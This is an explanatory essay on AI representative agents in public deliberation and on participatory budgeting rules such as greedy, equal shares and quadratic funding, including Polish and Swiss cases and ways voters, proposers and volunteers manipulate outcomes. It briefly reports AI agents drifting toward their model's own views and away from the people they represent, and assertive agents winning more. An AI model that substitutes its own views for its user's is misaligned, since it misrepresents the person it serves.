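Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that an AI mediator saves the human mediator's time but not the participants'. People who want a statement to reflect their views still have to write something, read the drafts and come back when the discussion moves on. An AI representative could interview someone once and then take part in many discussions for them. A resident who could never spare 40 hours for an assembly might have time for one interview.

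In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a large test of this idea, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The study started with 368 simulated people whose ages, genders and occupations followed those of the American population. An agent interviewed each simulated person, then joined four other agents in a discussion. In each round, every agent sent one message, and then a separate AI system called the policy writer revised a draft of the group's decision.

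At first the agents wrote rules for large teams of AI agents. They agreed so easily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point allowed. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities instead, so that one priority could gain only if another lost. On privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data and giving people ownership of their data. The researchers started 6,000 of these discussions and kept 5,947, dropping the rest because a model refused to discuss biological research.

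They measured influence by how close the group's budget came to what the represented person had wanted beforehand. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets' percentages. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the score is 100 − 20 = 80. A person with average tastes will score well even if their agent achieves nothing, but this doesn't bias the comparison because the researchers gave the agents their instructions at random.

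Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their person's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than giving them accurately. Agents that spoke later in each round also had more influence, perhaps because the policy writer had just read their message. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

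The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. The same instructions helped again.

| Change to one agent | Gain in score (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| Preferences stated in numbers | 2.45 |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 |
| Strongest Gemini model instead of the weakest | 1.28 |

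These effects are small, but each is about half the size of the benefit of having an agent at all. On average, the budget of a person's own group scored 75, about six points more than the 68.8 scored by the budgets of groups in which the person had no agent. Going from 5 words per message to 100 adds about 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least adds about 3.1. If the two effects add together, someone who knows which instructions to give gains about as much from them as from having an agent.

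### The test with 746 people

The simulated characters couldn't show whether real people would want such an agent. Anthis and colleagues therefore recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing their predictions after seeing the data. After they excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, 746 remained. Each person tried three procedures in random order, each on a different subject:

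- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget with four AI agents playing simulated characters.
- With an AI representative, the agent interviewed the person and then debated with the other four agents for them.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four made-up interviews and wrote the budget without any debate.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. On these ratings, representatives closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap between the single AI and direct discussion, a little over half. The researchers write that representatives closed 68% of the gap, which fits the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire. On a questionnaire about fairness, people rated the representative and direct discussion about equally.

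Even in direct discussion, no participant talked with another person. The other four members of the group were AI agents, and some people found it hard to keep up with them. The 7.6 therefore isn't a rating of anything like a citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, about half of the participants said they would still prefer the agent. The task, dividing percentages among four priorities, was also much simpler than deciding where a flood wall should go. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

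### Agency and assertive agents

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. Some still felt they had lost control, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People with less cooperative agents were keener on using a representative. This creates a problem for anyone running such a system, because people like assertive agents, and those agents get more of what their users want. If everyone asks for one, nobody gains an advantage and the discussions get worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often an agent can speak. Organisers could also easily address two of the advantages by capping message length and shuffling the speaking order each round.

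The researchers see agents as a way to extend participation, mainly to discussions that people couldn't join themselves. Some of these discussions are too technical for most people, and others involve information that a company or government won't release. The second kind is more troubling because people who can't see the information can't judge whether their agent used it well.

### Whether the agents keep people's differences

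AI agents representing different people might still express similar views. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own views as a debate went on. In their own trial run, 916 of the 1,000 sets of rules required human approval for some kinds of action, which is consistent with this drift but may simply mean that the idea is popular. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports the same tendency. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), an all-human network kept the widest range of opinions, although the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each.

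Using several companies' models might keep more variety in the discussion, but people whose agents run on the most persuasive model would have an advantage. Giving everyone the same model removes that advantage but leaves every agent with the same bias. The region would do better to check the result against people, for example by asking a random sample of voters what they want and comparing the range of their answers with the range of positions their agents argued for.

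### People who aren't there to change their minds

In a good discussion, people learn things and revise their opinions, which an agent can't do for them. Philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that systems of this kind treat people's preferences as fixed at the first survey. Even if people could update them later, they would miss the experience of facing someone who disagrees and coming to see that person's side. Lazar and Manuali think this experience is valuable in itself and makes people more willing to compromise.

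The DeepMind study partly answers the first complaint. People who used a representative changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points afterwards, compared with 15.4 for those who took part directly, so most of the change didn't depend on being in the discussion. It's less clear that the change was an improvement, since all the arguments people heard came from AI systems. The second complaint still applies, because nobody in the study met an opponent.

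### Doubts about the whole approach

Lazar and Manuali judge these systems against six things that democracy is supposed to provide: equal standing, public control over those in power, a chance to take part, a way for losers to accept defeat, a chance to change one's preferences by engaging with others, and better decisions. They conclude that language models should be kept out of formal decisions, mainly because the losers would have little reason to accept the outcome. Anyone can recount the ballots after a majority vote, but a loser can't inspect how a language model produced an outcome or expect the same answer from a second run.

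This is a strong argument against letting a model decide, but a weaker one against letting it draft statements. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people ranked the final statements themselves, and anyone could have counted those rankings. The model still had agenda-setting power, because people could only rank the statements it showed them. Letting participants add their own statements would weaken that power considerably.

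Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracy lacks proposals, and suspect that people endorse AI-written compromises because the compromises are vague or little is at stake. The suspicion about low stakes is reasonable, since none of the experiments settled anything the participants would have to live with. But their doubt about proposals is too broad. A model given everyone's comments might well suggest the cheaper flood wall that the region's ballot leaves out.

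They are more hopeful about informal uses, such as helping people find information or understand one another's views before a decision. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) similarly treats such systems as tools for discovering what people might agree on and warns against using them for binding decisions.

Using AI to draft the page on the back of the ballot should satisfy most of these critics. A model could draft one statement for the assembly's majority and another for its minority. Each side would correct its own statement and approve the final wording, or could discard the draft and write its own. All 100 voters would then mark their ballots themselves.

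## Turning votes into a set of funded projects

Before the vote, the region has to choose what to ask its 100 voters and which rule to use to aggregate their answers. Both choices affect what gets built. With the same voters, the region could fund flood defences and leave 40 of them with nothing, or skip the defences and fund something for everyone.

### What a ballot can find out

An approval ballot is quick to fill in, but it doesn't record whether a voter would quite like a project or desperately needs it. Other ballots collect more information but take more work to fill in.

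| Ballot | What a voter does | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Ticks every project she supports | Which projects she wants | Which she wants most |
| Budget | Picks projects that together fit the budget | What she would buy if she decided alone | Projects she likes but couldn't fit in |
| Points | Divides a fixed number of points | Roughly how strongly she feels | Projects she likes but had no points left for |
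| Ranking | Puts projects in order | Which she would give up first | How big the gaps are |

Polish cities have tried several of these. National law requires major cities to allocate at least 0.5% of their annual spending through participatory budgeting. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) describe the cities' different ballots in *Participatory Budgeting*. Voters in Kraków gave three points to one project, two to another and one to a third, and those in Częstochowa divided ten points as they liked. In Wrocław, voters could choose only one local and one citywide project, which seems to have discouraged people from proposing small, cheap ones.

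In 2018 and 2019, Warsaw's voters could pick as many projects as they liked within the budget for their area. From 2020, they could approve up to 15 projects in their district, whatever the cost. Szczupska (2025), in *Cost Considerations in Participatory Budgeting*, found that the number of winning projects fell from 881 and 850 under the budget ballot to 385 and 341 under the approval ballot. The average winning project cost about 70,000 złoty before the change and more than 150,000 after it.

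The new ballot probably caused only part of this. In 2020 the city also replaced about 90 mostly local votes with 18 district votes and a citywide one, and people proposed more expensive projects. Szczupska therefore asked 180 Warsaw residents to vote twice on the same 50 projects, once with each ballot. With a budget of 10 million złoty, the budget ballots funded 21 projects, while the approval ballots, which allowed up to ten choices, funded 10. Voters found the budget ballot harder, but more of those who gave feedback wanted the city to use it (46%, against 28% for approvals). The volunteers came partly from Facebook groups about the city's budget, so they may be more patient than most voters.

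Szczupska also recounted both sets of ballots by votes per złoty rather than by total votes. Both sets then funded the same 37 projects, so here the counting rule mattered more than the type of ballot. Similarly, a budget ballot would change nothing in the invented region, because the three projects that the sixty want together cost exactly 100 million.

### The greedy rule

The vast majority of cities that use participatory budgeting count votes with the greedy rule, according to Faliszewski and colleagues. Under this rule, the region would spend its whole budget on the flood defences, the drug programme and the tutoring service, which have 60 votes each. Together these projects have 60 × 3 = 180 approvals, more than any other affordable set. But the 25 river supporters and the 15 archive supporters, who make up 40% of the voters, would get nothing they voted for.

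Ranking projects by votes per million doesn't help. The drug programme and the tutoring service get 2 votes per million, the flood defences 1.5, and the river and the archive 1 each, so the same three win.

Real voters' tastes overlap more, and the greedy rule often leaves out far fewer of them. Pabulib, an online library of participatory budgeting data that Faliszewski and colleagues set up, shows the share of voters who got at least one project they had approved. That share was 91.3% in Warsaw's citywide vote for 2026 but only 61.0% in Łódź in 2022, where more than 35,000 people got none of the projects they had approved. This measure is generous, since someone who approves ten projects and gets one counts as represented.

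### Giving each voter an equal share

The method of equal shares, which computer scientists developed from 2020, starts by dividing the budget among the voters. In the region, each voter gets 1 million to spend, though only on paper. The rule then repeats three steps:

1. Find the projects whose supporters can pay for them from what they have left.
2. Among these, fund the project that costs its supporters least each.
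3. Subtract what each supporter paid.

The drug programme and the tutoring service would each cost the sixty 30/60 = 0.5 million per person. The flood defences would cost them 0.67 million per person, and the river restoration and the archive would each cost their own supporters 1 million per person. The rule therefore funds the drug programme and the tutoring service first, in either order. This uses up the sixty's money, so they can't pay for the flood defences. The river supporters then spend their 25 million on the restoration, and the archive supporters spend their 15 million on the archive.

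If some supporters of a project have too little money left to pay an equal share, they pay all they have and the others split the remaining cost equally. In an example from *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, five people want a park that costs 250 euros, but three of them have only 43 euros left each. The other two pay about 60.50 euros each.

The general rule uses a price per unit of satisfaction, ρ. If voter *i* has *bᵢ* left and would get satisfaction *uᵢ* from a project, she pays *ρuᵢ*, or all of *bᵢ* if she has less than that. The project is affordable at the price for which

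min(*b*₁, *ρu*₁) + min(*b*₂, *ρu*₂) + … = cost,

and the rule funds the project with the lowest such price.

So far *uᵢ* has been 1 for every project a voter approves, which makes her satisfaction the number of winning projects she approved. It can instead be set to the project's cost, which assumes that a 40 million project is worth more to its supporters than a 30 million one. The price in the first round is then one divided by the number of supporters, so the sixty's three projects tie. If the flood defences win the tie, each of the sixty pays 0.67 million. Together they have 20 million left, too little for either of their other projects. The river and the archive are still funded.

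| Rule | Projects funded | Spent (millions) | Approvals met | Voters with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Flood defences, drugs, tutoring | 100 | 180 | 40 |
| Equal shares, counting projects | Drugs, tutoring, river, archive | 100 | 160 | 0 |
| Equal shares, counting money (flood defences win the tie) | Flood defences, river, archive | 80 | 100 | 0 |

If the drug programme or the tutoring service wins the tie instead, the other is chosen next. The result is then the same as when counting projects, so a coin toss would decide whether the region gets a flood wall.

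It is hard to say which measure is better. Szczupska cites an experiment in which Israeli and Polish students preferred outcomes that funded more of the projects people had approved, whatever the projects cost. But the sixty might prefer the flood defences to both their other projects combined, and the region could find this out with a points ballot. Suppose each gives three points to the flood defences and one to each of the others. The flood defences then cost 40/180 = 0.22 million per point, against 0.5 million for the others, and win the first round without a tie.

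### Money left over

Equal shares often leaves much of the budget unspent because many projects have too few supporters to pay for them. When Faliszewski and colleagues applied it to past Polish votes, it spent an average of 32% of the budget in citywide counts and 50% when each district had its own count.

One remedy is to spend the leftover money with the greedy rule. Another is to rerun the count with slightly larger shares, enlarging them until the next increase would exceed the real budget. Enlarging the shares raised spending to 98% of the budget in citywide counts and 88% in district ones. Then applying the greedy rule to what was left raised it to 99.9% and 95%.

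Neither remedy would spend the region's leftover 20 million, because every remaining project costs more than that. Larger shares would let the sixty add the drug programme or the tutoring service, but that would bring the total to 110 million, which is over budget. The region would have to save the money for next year or offer a smaller tutoring service.

### What the voters can count on

The idea behind proportionality is that a quarter of the voters, if they agree on what they want, should be able to decide how to spend a quarter of the money. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, give the exact version, which theorists call extended justified representation. Take any set of projects *P* and any group of *s* voters, out of *n*, who all approve everything in *P*. If the group's share of the budget *B* is enough to pay for the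 set, so that

(*s*/*n*) × *B* ≥ cost of *P*,

then at least one member of the group must get as much satisfaction from the winning projects as *P* would have given her.

The promise to one member applies again to the rest of the group, as long as enough members remain to afford *P*. Promising this satisfaction to every member would be stronger, but in some elections no set of projects can achieve that.

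The greedy result violates even the weaker guarantee, because the river supporters get nothing even though their 25 million share would pay for the restoration. Equal shares always meets the guarantee if satisfaction is measured by the number of approved projects that win. In this example, the group of sixty could buy at most two of its projects with its 60 million share, and it gets two.

The version that counts money can break it. The sixty could have bought the drug programme and the tutoring service, together worth 60 million, but they get only the flood defences, worth 40 million. The method's inventors proved that such a shortfall is always smaller than the cost of one project. Here, adding the drug programme would raise the sixty's total to 70 million.

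Proportionality lowers total satisfaction, in the region's case from 180 approvals to 160. Thach and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by having language models write new rules as computer programs. They tested each program on past votes and used the best ones as examples for the next round. On more than 600 real elections, the resulting rules generally satisfied voters more than existing proportional rules did and scored similarly on fairness. But a good average on past elections is weaker protection than a proof that covers every election, particularly for a small group that has to trust the rule before it knows the result.

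### Quadratic voting and funding

Quadratic voting is meant to measure how strongly people feel. Each voter gets a stock of credits, and casting *v* votes for one project takes *v*² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. If everyone in the region gets 27 credits, each of the sixty can cast three votes for each of their three projects, and each river or archive supporter can cast five votes for a single project. The sixty's projects then get 180 votes each, the river gets 125 and the archive gets 75. The river now has 69% as many votes as the flood defences, up from 42%, but if the region funds projects in order of votes, the same three still win.

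Quadratic funding applies a similar idea to donations. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, who proposed it in 2018, would add up the square roots of the donations to a project and square the total. The project receives that sum, and a sponsor pays whatever the donors haven't. If each of the 25 river supporters gives 40,000, the calculation is

(25 × √40,000)² = (25 × 200)² = 25 million.

The supporters pay 1 million of the 25 million and the sponsor pays 24 million. If one person gave the whole 1 million, the river would get only 1 million.

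In theory, this gives a public good the right amount of money, but only if a given sum matters equally to everyone and people don't coordinate their donations. A rich person can give 40,000 without much thought, and the formula treats the gift as a sign of strong feeling. Giving everyone equal voting credits avoids this problem, though people who care little about any project will probably spend all their credits anyway.

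Coordination is harder to deal with. A rich river supporter with 1 million could donate 40,000 and give 24 friends 40,000 each to donate, which would turn the 1 million into 25 million. The sponsor would also need about 136 million on top of the donations to fund all five projects this way, which is more than the region has.

### Equal shares in three towns

Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków, held the first public vote with equal shares in April 2023. Aarau in Switzerland and Świecie in northern Poland followed that year. Pournaras (2025) reports how many projects the greedy rule would have funded in each town.

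| | Wieliczka | Aarau | Świecie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1 million złoty | 50,000 francs | 1.07 million złoty |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 | 2,553 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Funded by equal shares | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Greedy rule would have funded | 23 | 7 | 9 |

Who benefits from the funded projects is more informative than how many there are, since one good bridge can be worth more than ten benches. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 18% of Wieliczka's voters got none of the projects they had approved, compared with 28% under the greedy rule. The greedy rule would also have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects. In Aarau, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the greedy rule would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district, whereas equal shares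 funded projects in every district.

These comparisons assume that people would have proposed and approved the same projects under the greedy rule. Some of the people who made the Wieliczka comparisons also helped invent the method, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

Wieliczka's voters started with about 151 złoty each. Much of this would have gone unspent, so the organisers raised each share to 313 złoty, and the winning projects then cost 995,079 złoty in total. One project that cost 50,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 49,998 złoty left. Flis and colleagues could tell those supporters exactly where the rest of their shares had gone, including 38,700 złoty spent on a more popular plan to improve green areas.

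About half of Wieliczka's voters approved only one project, and for many of them that project wasn't funded. Świecie therefore required voters to approve at least three, as *Świecie 2023* explains. This gives the rule more approvals to use, but some people will tick projects they don't care about to reach three, and their shares of the budget may then help pay for those projects. Świecie also rejected any project whose percentage of voters was less than a third of its percentage of the budget. One project that cost 48.2% of the budget needed about 16% of the voters and got 14.7%.

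Each voter in Aarau divided ten points among at least three projects. In *Stadtidee*, the city's own review, Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025) acknowledge that the method was hard to explain, although most people surveyed wanted to keep it. The city had hoped for 5,000 voters. It spent about 59,000 francs on outside advisers, publicity and events, more than the 50,000 it offered for projects. By the end of 2024, residents had carried out nine of the 17 winning projects and abandoned three, including one for public bicycle pumps that could not be done within its budget.

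All three budgets were small, and none could have paid for a flood wall. The wider evidence comes from recounts. Faliszewski and colleagues recounted votes from seven Polish cities and concluded that equal shares would have been considerably fairer than the greedy rule. They also found that cities could often stop dividing the money among districts or categories in advance, because a proportional rule already protects smaller groups. Merging the separate budgets would have increased voters' total satisfaction. Recounts can't show how people would have changed their votes under a different rule.

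### Combining votes with group judgement

People who vote on public projects may be unsure whether to choose what they like or what would be good for everyone. This happened in Winterthur, Switzerland, where a foundation lets a committee of residents chosen by lot give about 400,000 francs a year to cultural projects. In 2024 the committee distributed half the money through a vote using the method of equal shares and the other half through group discussion. The most popular projects won funding in the vote, so the groups never discussed them.

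*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how the 2025 committee combined the two. Its 38 members agreed on eight aims, such as bringing people together or supporting newcomers, and gave each a weight. They decided that half the budget should be allocated according to these aims and the other half according to their own votes.

On March 1, 2025, 36 of the members met to choose among 121 proposals. In the morning, small groups each judged projects against one aim and gave them points. In the afternoon, each member divided 20 points among at least three projects. The rule treated each aim as an extra voter with its own money, so an aim with 19% of the weight was given 19% of the groups' half. A bicycle tour by a puppet theatre, which cost 14,893 francs, received 37 points from 17 members and 26 from the groups, and it needed both to be funded.

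The committee funded 43 projects. The greedy rule would have funded 35 using only the members' votes, or 33 using only the groups' points. Because neither alternative used both votes and points, the comparison can't separate the effect of equal shares from the effect of combining the two. Yang also helped design the process, and Scheurer works for the foundation. They acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about whether a rule with such weights is still proportional.

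Afterwards, each member and each aim got a receipt showing which projects their money had funded. The region could print similar receipts cheaply. One of the sixty would see that half a million of her share went to the drug programme and half a million to the tutoring service, leaving nothing for the flood defences. Even if she disliked the result, she would know how to change her vote next time.

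### Costs that nobody knows yet

These rules treat a project's cost as a fixed number, but the cost of AI work can be hard to predict. An AI system searching for a drug may find a good candidate in the first week or run for months, and the price of computing power may change in the meantime.

A small error can change the result, as it can under the greedy rule. Suppose the region uses equal shares and counts projects, and the estimate for the drug programme rises from 30 million to 31 million. The sixty buy the tutoring service first and have 30 million left, 1 million less than the drug programme costs. They get one project instead of two, and 30 million of the region's budget stays unspent. Enlarging the shares doesn't help, because funding the drug programme as well would bring the total to 101 million, which is over budget.

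Winterthur's committee could reduce a project's request by up to 20%, which would solve this problem if the drug programme can run on slightly less money. The region could also run the count many times with costs drawn from plausible ranges, then negotiate over any project that wins or loses by a small margin. It might be better to fund only the drug programme's computer search at first and vote on the trials once there is something to test.

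### Projects that need or exclude one another

The usual versions of these rules also assume that a voter's satisfaction with a set of projects is the sum of her satisfaction with each. This assumption often fails when projects share AI systems. For example, the drug programme and the tutoring service might both need a computing centre, but few people would approve a computing centre for its own sake. A rule that treats the centre as a separate project could easily fund the tutoring service without the centre it needs.

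Combining projects that need each other can help or backfire, depending on the rule. An earlier example joined the flood defences and the river restoration into one project for 65 million, which got the river restored under the greedy rule. Under equal shares, counting projects, the same combination prevents the restoration. The combined project costs its 85 supporters 0.76 million each, so the sixty buy the drug programme and the tutoring service first and have nothing left for it. The river supporters can't pay 65 million alone, so they lose a restoration they could have bought by themselves as a separate project.

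Some projects exclude one another, like the full flood wall and the smaller one for 25 million. If the region lists both and builds at most one, the smaller wall costs the sixty only 0.42 million each, which makes it the cheapest project per supporter. They could buy it along with either the drug programme or the tutoring service, and the river and the archive would still be funded. The total is 95 million, everyone gets something, and most of the houses are protected from flooding, so the cheaper design helps the region more than any change of rule would.

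### Projects too large for any group

Equal shares can reject a project that nearly everyone wants. If 85 of the 100 voters approve a flood barrier that costs 90 million, their shares total only 85 million. Enlarging the shares might close the gap, but not if the other 15 also want their archive, since the two projects together cost 105 million and the budget is 100 million. The greedy rule would build the barrier and leave the 15 with nothing. Yang and Scheurer mention a newer variant of equal shares that compromises between the two rules by allowing some overspending on projects with broad support.

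The region might instead decide that flood protection is too important to leave to the vote, and pay for it first. This favours the sixty who support the drug programme and the tutoring service. After the region spends 40 million on the original wall, each voter has only 0.6 million. The river supporters then have 15 million and the archive supporters 9 million, too little for either group's project. The sixty can afford either the drug programme or the tutoring service. If the region spends the remaining 30 million with the greedy rule, it funds the other one too. The result is the same as if it had used the greedy rule from the start, and 40 people get nothing except whatever protection the wall gives them.

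### Benefits to people who didn't vote for them

Equal shares charges only the people who approved a project, even if others benefit from it. This creates the same free-rider problem as in the village, with approvals in place of money. Suppose ten of the river supporters live behind the proposed wall and honestly approve it as well. If the region counts money, the flood defences now have 70 votes and win the first round. Each of the ten pays 0.57 million, which leaves the 25 river supporters with about 19 million in total, too little for the restoration. If the ten had approved only the river, and the flood defences had won the tie, the ten would have got both projects.

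The problem is worse for projects that help many people a little. Once AI agents have built a good tutoring program or an open collection of medical data, another person can often use it at little extra cost, and many of those who benefit will be people who live elsewhere or haven't been born yet. No one would spend their personal share on those benefits.

Winterthur's method offers a partial answer. The region could give a tenth of the budget to a group, chosen by lot, that judges projects by what they do for people who aren't voting. The voters would then have 0.9 million each, and supporters of the river restoration would be 2.5 million short of its cost. They would need to persuade the group that the restoration helps the people downstream.

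## Preventing manipulation

Under equal shares, a river supporter who lives behind the proposed flood wall may do better by leaving the wall off her ballot, even though she wants it built. Few people would call that fraud, but a company can also overstate the price of its project, and someone in another country can send thousands of comments under strangers' names. A defence against one of these tactics often does nothing to stop the others.

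### Voters who hide what they want

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Their theorem covers rules that use voters' rankings to pick one winner from three or more options, involve no randomness and allow any option to win under some set of rankings. The only exceptions among these are rules that always pick the same voter's top choice.

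With approval ballots, a voter can't get more of the projects she likes funded by lying if every project costs the same and the region funds the five with the most approvals. Dropping a project she likes can only hurt it, and approving one she dislikes can only help it. But lying can work when costs differ. Suppose the budget is 100 million, and a flood barrier that costs 100 million is tied at 50 votes with two other projects that cost 50 million each. The barrier wins ties. If a voter who likes all three approves them all, the greedy rule funds only the barrier, but if she drops the barrier from her ballot, it funds the other two.

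Proportional rules have the same weakness even when costs are equal, as Peters showed in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021). One of his examples uses proportional approval voting, which counts a voter's first approved winner as 1, her second as 1/2 and her third as 1/3, then picks the set of winners with the highest total. Suppose five residents can fund three of four equally priced projects. All five approve the flood defences and the drug programme. Three of them also approve the tutoring service, and the other two also approve the river restoration.

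| Set of winners | Total if everyone is honest | Total if one river supporter ticks only the river |
|---|---|---|
| Flood defences, drugs, tutoring | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| Flood defences, drugs, river | 8.17 | 7.33 |

The river supporter gets all three projects she likes by pretending not to want the two popular ones. Peters proved that no rule with a fixed number of winners can prevent this and still meet a very weak standard of proportionality. With *k* winners, the standard requires a project to win only if at least 1/*k* of the voters approve only that project and no other voter approves it. The proof also assumes that the rule won't fund projects nobody approves.

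*Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) found the same conflict when people approve parties that can each win several seats. It also found that the conflict disappears if there are enough seats for each voter to fill an equal number alone, because this is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie. In the region, this would mean giving each voter a million to spend separately, so nobody would build the flood wall.

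Voters who cooperate can manipulate the outcome in more ways. Someone whose favourite project is sure to win can also approve a friend's project, which may get it funded without making her worse off. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) proves that no reasonable approval rule can prevent all such favours if it leaves at least two options unfunded.

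It is harder to say how often people vote strategically. Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe, in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), estimated from Japanese election results that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic. They estimated that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. A strategic voter whose favourite has a good chance of winning has no reason to switch. There is much less evidence from participatory budgeting. The many voters in Wieliczka who approved only one project may have been free riding, but some were probably parents who cared about only one playground.

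To vote strategically, people have to guess how others will vote, and few residents can do that for a list of 20 projects. An AI assistant could guess for them from polls and past results, then suggest the ballot that would benefit its user most. But if all supporters of a popular project took the same advice to leave it off their ballots, it would get no votes. Organisers can make such advice less reliable by keeping running totals secret until voting closes, without reducing anyone's privacy.

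### Proposers who ask for too much

People who propose projects usually know the true cost better than anyone else, and may have far more to gain than a single voter. *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) analyses pricing as a game. Each proposer asks for the highest price at which the project still wins, provided it covers the cost of delivery. In this game, the votes are fixed and every proposer knows them.

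In the region, suppose the other proposers ask for their real costs and ties go to the project listed first. Under the greedy rule, the flood defences take 40 million and leave 60 million, so the drug programme can double its request from 30 million to 60 million and still be funded, leaving nothing for the tutoring service. Under the version of equal shares that counts projects, the drug programme loses if it asks for 35 million, because the sixty have only 30 million left after buying the cheaper tutoring service.

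The table shows the highest price at which each project could win before the region spends any leftover money, if every other project were priced at its real cost. "None" means the project loses at any price that covers its cost.

| Project | Real cost (millions) | Greedy | Equal shares, counting projects | Equal shares, counting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood defences | 40 | 100 | none | 60 |
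| Drug programme | 30 | 60 | 30 | none |
| Tutoring service | 30 | 30 | 30 | none |
| River restoration | 25 | none | 25 | 25 |
| Minority-language archive | 15 | none | 15 | 15 |

Under equal shares, a project can never cost more than its supporters' combined share of the budget, which is 60 million for the sixty who support the flood defences. If the region measures satisfaction by money spent, the proposers of the flood defences can ask for the full 60 million, because a higher price counts as more satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction by the number of projects funded limits prices more tightly when a proposer's supporters also like something cheaper.

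Faliszewski and colleagues tested this with votes from a district of Warsaw and part of Amsterdam. In each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen proposer raised a winning project's price or cut a losing one's by up to a tenth. Under the greedy rule, the whole budget went to the most popular project. Under the version of equal shares that counts projects, prices ended up roughly in line with each project's number of approvals. The version that counts money produced fewer, more expensive winners, which the researchers think can be an advantage because cities struggle to manage many tiny projects.

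In practice, unlike in the model, proposers don't know the votes in advance, and voters may reject a project that looks overpriced. The model also leaves out underbidding, where a proposer asks for less than the project costs. Under the version of equal shares that counts projects, a builder could win by quoting 30 million for the 40 million flood defences, then ask for the rest when the wall is half finished.

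AI may make costs harder for outsiders to check. A company whose agents can screen chemical compounds in a week could still quote for a year of chemists' time. Independent estimates would help, if the estimators know what the agents can do. The region could also pay audited costs instead of the quoted price, but then the contractor would have little reason to look for savings.

### Schools that bring their parents

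Milena Kowalska, a councillor in the Polish town of Ostrów Wielkopolski, worries about groups that vote honestly but in large numbers. She told Democracy Technologies that a school that wants a playground will always beat an ordinary neighbourhood project, because it can get its parents to vote and has a principal who advocates for it full-time. She thinks the town should usually pay for school projects from its main budget, since it funds the schools anyway.

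The parents don't seem to be cheating, since they live in the town, their children will use the playground, and campaigns are supposed to get people to vote. Kowalska herself says that competing to win builds bonds between residents. She has a stronger case against the school as an institution. A principal can campaign during paid hours and write to every family on the school's contact list, while neighbours who want a bench have to knock on doors in the evening. A narrow rule would deal with this by barring public institutions from using staff time or contact lists to campaign unless rival projects get the same help.

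Ostrów instead reserves about 20% of the budget for educational projects. This limits how much schools can take from other projects, but it also guarantees them that share even in years when residents would rather have a park.

Equal shares limits an organised group's influence more than the greedy rule does. Suppose 500 people in a neighbourhood vote without any campaign, and a school brings in 300 parents. If the 500 scatter their votes over many projects, the greedy rule may fund everything the school wants before anything else. Under equal shares, the parents control 37.5% of the money. In a neighbourhood of 10,000, that is still far more than their 3% share of the population, because the rule divides the money among those who vote. The vote's organisers can correct this only by getting more of the other residents to take part.

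### Volunteers who lie to get a seat

A school can't bring 300 parents to a citizens' assembly that chooses its members by lot. But volunteers report their own characteristics, and the quotas give some answers much better odds of selection than others. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with numbers based on a real assembly. A panel of ten will discuss climate policy, with eight seats for people more concerned about climate change and two for people less concerned, in proportion to the population. Of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned.

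A concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats, so her chance is 8/96, or about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats, so her chance rises to 2/5, or 40%. If she gets in this way, people who really are less concerned hold one seat instead of two.

No selection method can remove this incentive and still satisfy the quotas, but methods differ in how much a volunteer can gain by lying. Flanigan and colleagues found that Leximin, the widely used algorithm that raises the lowest chances of selection, does badly. In one constructed case, a volunteer with no chance of a seat can guarantee one by lying. They suggest recruiting more volunteers and using an algorithm that keeps the highest chance of selection as low as possible. The most a volunteer can gain by lying then roughly halves each time the number of volunteers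 doubles.

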